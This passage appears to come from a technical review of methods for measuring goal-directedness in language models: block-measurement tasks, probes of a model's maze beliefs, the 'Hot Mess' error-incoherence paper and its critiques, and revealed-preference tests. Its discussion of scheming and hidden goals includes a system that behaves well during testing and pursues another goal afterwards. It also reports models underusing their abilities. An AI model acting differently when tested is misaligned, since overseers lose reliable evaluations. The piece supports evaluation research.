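Taking more measurements makes it much less likely that the shorter of two blocks will be mistaken for the taller. Suppose the choice for second place in the tower is between a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block. With one measurement of each, the shorter block looks taller about 20% of the time. With four measurements of each, this happens about 5% of the time, and with ten, less than 1%.

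In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They left out reasoning models, which frequently made up the environment's replies. Most of the models tested did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and their shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task were within statistical uncertainty. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern of failure shows what the method can detect.

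Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built suboptimal towers without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models on the full Plan and Execute task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on that task, but scored highly because they made similar mistakes when building was the whole task.

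The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better on Information Gathering when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that the answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level predicted from its measured abilities.

### Ability measured apart from motivation

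The method assumes that a model uses its abilities more fully on a small task than on a large one. Suppose a mouse can smell every piece of cheese but takes the right door only 80% of the time, both in single rooms and on long walks. The tester will conclude that 80% is the mouse's limit and give it a score of 1. The score therefore compares performance on large tasks with performance on small ones, and both may fall short of what the model can do.

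This problem is especially clear in the height-estimation test. A model can always improve its estimate by taking another measurement, so its errors depend partly on when it stops. Everitt and colleagues use those errors to measure ability, but they also use the number of measurements in the same test as an alternative measure of goal-directedness. A model that stops early in both settings will seem less capable and more goal-directed than it is.

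They argue that the results support their assumption, because otherwise the models would have scored 1 everywhere or conversation length would explain the drop. To check the second possibility, they led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse in some settings. This is good evidence that the models used some abilities less fully in larger tasks, but it does not show that they used them fully in the small ones.

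The prediction also assumes that the model knows how to combine its abilities. If it doesn't, a low score may reflect poor planning. Judging from the logs, the models nearly always seem to have had the right general idea, but on three of the four tasks the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best. A task can also be broken down in several ways, and a model may get full marks under one breakdown but not under another.

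Finally, a model may have learned a competing goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model with that training could take few measurements because it is also trying to be brief. The test measures goal-directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, so a low score does not mean that the model has no goals.

### Reading the agent's beliefs

A capable agent can also fail because it is wrong about its situation. A mouse that wrongly believes the cheese has moved may walk away from it while still trying to reach it. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate such mistakes from a lack of goal-directedness by decoding how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, represented the mazes it was moving through.

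The experiment used 300 generated mazes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with obstacle densities from 0 (open) to 1 (a maze with no circular routes). The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. It attempted each maze ten times, and a standard search algorithm supplied the optimal moves for comparison. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference to performance. This is evidence that the model wasn't following a rule such as "head right and down", which would have failed in many of the altered mazes.

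In mazes where the agent needed a key to open a door on its route, it reached the goal every time. But in mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

To decode the model's beliefs, the researchers trained a small neural network on the model's activations from just before it began to reason. This network, called a probe, took the coordinates of a square and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. It was right about 70% of the time. In the 11 by 11 mazes it reached 76%, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, but it was poor at identifying walls.

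The researchers then worked out the optimal moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. The last column of the table shows how many of the agent's mistakes would have been optimal moves if the decoded map were accurate.

| Obstacle density | Moves optimal in the real maze | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | none to explain |
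| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across the five maze sizes, the decoded maps account for 58% of the mistakes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures are due to inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Some of these matches would occur by chance. In an open area, a goal placed at random makes any given direction optimal nearly half the time. The 88% and 82% figures are well above that. The 37% for the densest mazes is less impressive, since a map that pointed in one of the four directions at random would account for about 25% of mistakes.

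The decoded maps are also questionable as a measure of the agent's beliefs. If they accurately described its beliefs, they should predict its moves better than the real maze does, but at most densities they predict them worse. Averaged over maze sizes, 82.5% of moves are optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% in the real maze.

The researchers think this happens because they reduced a blurred representation to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real maze did. But each extra candidate can make more moves count as optimal, just as adding candidate goals lets more random policies pass a tolerant test. A fair comparison would also allow several positions in the real maze, for example random squares near the true ones.

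A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves together. Using activations from after the model's reasoning, the best version got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. The activations from before reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together, but the probe still got all five right only 7% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because guessing the same direction every time would probably do better.

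These probes look for specific information that a goal-seeking agent would need, so their results are easier to interpret than those of the LLaMA-2 classifier, which looked for traces of a type of training. However, a probe can find information that the model does not use. Altering activations to move the agent or the goal changed the model's choices only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The evidence linking the decoded maps to the agent's behaviour is therefore still mostly correlational.

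### Consistent and variable errors

Another way to study failures is to run a model repeatedly on the same task and see whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this approach to ask whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They divide a model's error into two parts:

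error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from their average. Their main quantity, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The variation here comes from running one trained model at least 30 times on each question, rather than from training a model several times, as in most uses of this decomposition.

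To apply the measure to the ten rooms, we score the cheese door 1 and the empty door 0, so the correct answer is always 1. If a mouse takes the wrong door with probability q, its average score is 1 − q, its squared bias is q², and its variance is q(1 − q). The squared bias and variance add up to q, so the total error over the ten rooms is the mouse's regret.

| Mouse | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
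|---|---|---|---|
| Always misses rooms 3 and 7 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Slips 20% of the time in every room | 0.4 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Slips 1% of the time in every room | 0.001 | 0.099 | 99% |
| Picks doors at random | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |

The measure clearly separates the first two mice, which have the same regret and the same known-utility MEG. But a mouse that almost always finds the cheese gets the highest score, and a mouse with no goal gets a lower one. It describes the type of error a system makes, not how goal-directed the system is overall.

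The paper's measure for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, works the same way. It records which unit tests a model's code passes and compares the result with a perfect record. For a single test, error-incoherence therefore equals the probability of passing. For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main measure uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the researchers report similar patterns with squared error.

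### Longer tasks and larger models

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from summer 2025 or earlier. Besides SWE-bench, the tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about AI safety. On every task, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. They split the runs at the median length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. However, instructing a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

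*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the effect could come from the questions. Longer reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible, so longer runs would end in more varied answers whatever the model. This is a reason not to treat the correlation as a fact about how language models pursue goals, although the correlation still stands.

A commenter on a different critique thought the finding was obvious, arguing that harder tasks produce more random mistakes while there is no reason for consistent misbehaviour to increase. Whether the finding follows from this depends on the mix of errors. If a mouse always misses rooms 3 and 7, raising its slip rate in the other eight rooms from 5% to 20% raises its error-incoherence from 16% to 36%. But if all its errors are random slips, the same increase lowers its error-incoherence from 95% to 80%.

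The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

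On GPQA, averaging o4-mini's answers over groups of runs reduced variance in proportion to the size of the group and left bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world usually can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

### What error patterns show about goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They still consider training a system towards a badly chosen goal a serious problem, since that would cause consistent errors.

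In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. The small networks in the imitation experiment missed the lowest point because they could not follow the algorithm, which does not suggest that they were aiming somewhere else. In a reply, one of the paper's authors asked what the distinction meant, since a lack of ability can also cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. But the distinction matters when bias is used as evidence of a goal. For example, a mouse that cannot smell mozzarella and a mouse that dislikes it will both miss every piece, with no variance. A separate test of their sense of smell could tell them apart.

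RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is close to 100%, but he does not see why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue harmful goals. The author replied that this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal would at least vary from one run to the next. That is true of the situations the test covers, but a system that behaves well during testing and pursues another goal afterwards would also have a low measured bias. The test could detect that goal only if it included the situations in which the system's behaviour changes.

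RobertM points out that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most experiments, while the abstract emphasises the exceptions. The author answered that error-incoherence clearly increases with intelligence in two of the three settings: the imitation task and a survey in which people ranked AI systems, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence. The third setting, which uses actual language models, gave mixed results, so it supports only the weaker claim that making models larger does not reliably remove variable errors.

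In the comments on the same post, another reader notes that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors varies its moves so that nobody can exploit it, and a tester who expected one correct move would count this variation as error. A different commenter defends a limited link between consistent failure and goals, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal should usually fail consistently because it knows which action serves that goal, whereas a confused system may not. This commenter considers the paper extremely weak evidence that much more capable systems will be prone to confusion rather than scheming. That seems fair, because the experiments used tasks with known correct answers and did not look for hidden goals.

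The authors accepted part of the criticism. They revised their blog post and replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the paper. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even the narrower term covers at least three mechanisms that need different remedies.

### Utilities from stated choices

A tester can also ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and look for a utility function that fits the answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits random-utility models, which tolerate inconsistent answers by treating each choice as partly random. In a common version of such a model, the probability of choosing x over y is

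P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(x) − u(y)]))

This is the soft-optimal formula for two actions, with β absorbed into the scale of the utilities. A model that chooses at random gets equal utilities for every option.

The order of the options can make a model appear to have a utility function when it has none. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the tester always lists outcomes alphabetically. The answers will be consistent with a preference for words near the start of the alphabet. If the tester asks every question in both orders, the model picks each outcome in a pair half the time, and the apparent preference disappears.

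Asking in both orders also lets the tester estimate the effects of preference and order separately. Suppose a model picks x over y 90% of the time when x comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds, ln(0.9/0.1) and ln(0.7/0.3), are 2.20 and 0.85. Half their sum, 1.52, is the difference in utility, and half the gap between them, 0.67, is the advantage of coming first. To check the effect of wording in a similar way, the tester can fit the utilities to answers to one version of the questions and see whether they predict the answers to another.

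Fitting a random-utility model can also make consistent but cyclic preferences look like noise. If a language model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each 80% of the time, the best fit gives all three options the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. A language model that answers at random would get the same fitted utilities. Comparing the predicted and observed choice rates for each pair would reveal the difference.

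### Giving a language model a budget

Economists' budget-based tests can reveal such contradictions directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as useful for language models because they turn vague claims about alignment into conditions that a model can fail. It notes, as a caution, that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. The theory assumes a single agent with explicit budgets, whereas these tests treat the prompt as something like a budget and the generated text as the chosen basket. A single efficiency score for "a language model" is therefore hard to interpret without repeated tests under different prompts.

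*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using Afriat's efficiency index in training as well as in testing. A developer would vary prices and incomes, compute the index of the model's choices, and penalise the model by 1 minus the index. The developer would need no labelled correct answers, because the index measures only how consistent the choices are with one another.

The paper acknowledges that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP. Suppose apples and pears each cost €1 per kilo, and a shopper with €10 buys 4 kg of apples and 6 kg of pears. The next week, pears cost €0.50, and she spends €10 on 10 kg of apples, although her earlier basket now costs only €7. Her choices contradict each other because she could also have bought 10 kg of apples in the first week. But the two baskets cost exactly the same that week, so even the smallest tolerance removes the comparison between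 them, and the index is 1. Prompts with round prices and incomes could easily produce such ties.

A penalty based on the index could also favour simple rules that have little to do with useful preferences. A model that always spends everything on apples gets a perfect index, as did the participants in the Dutch experiment who put every point in the blue account. If the rule is instead to buy whichever good comes first in the prompt, the tester can detect it by changing the order of the goods.

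Low scores are ambiguous for the same reason as failures in the block-building tasks. A language model may contradict itself because it has no stable preferences, or because it miscalculates which baskets it can afford. A tester could separately ask the model to calculate the cost of each basket, then check whether the contradictions occur mainly where its arithmetic is wrong.
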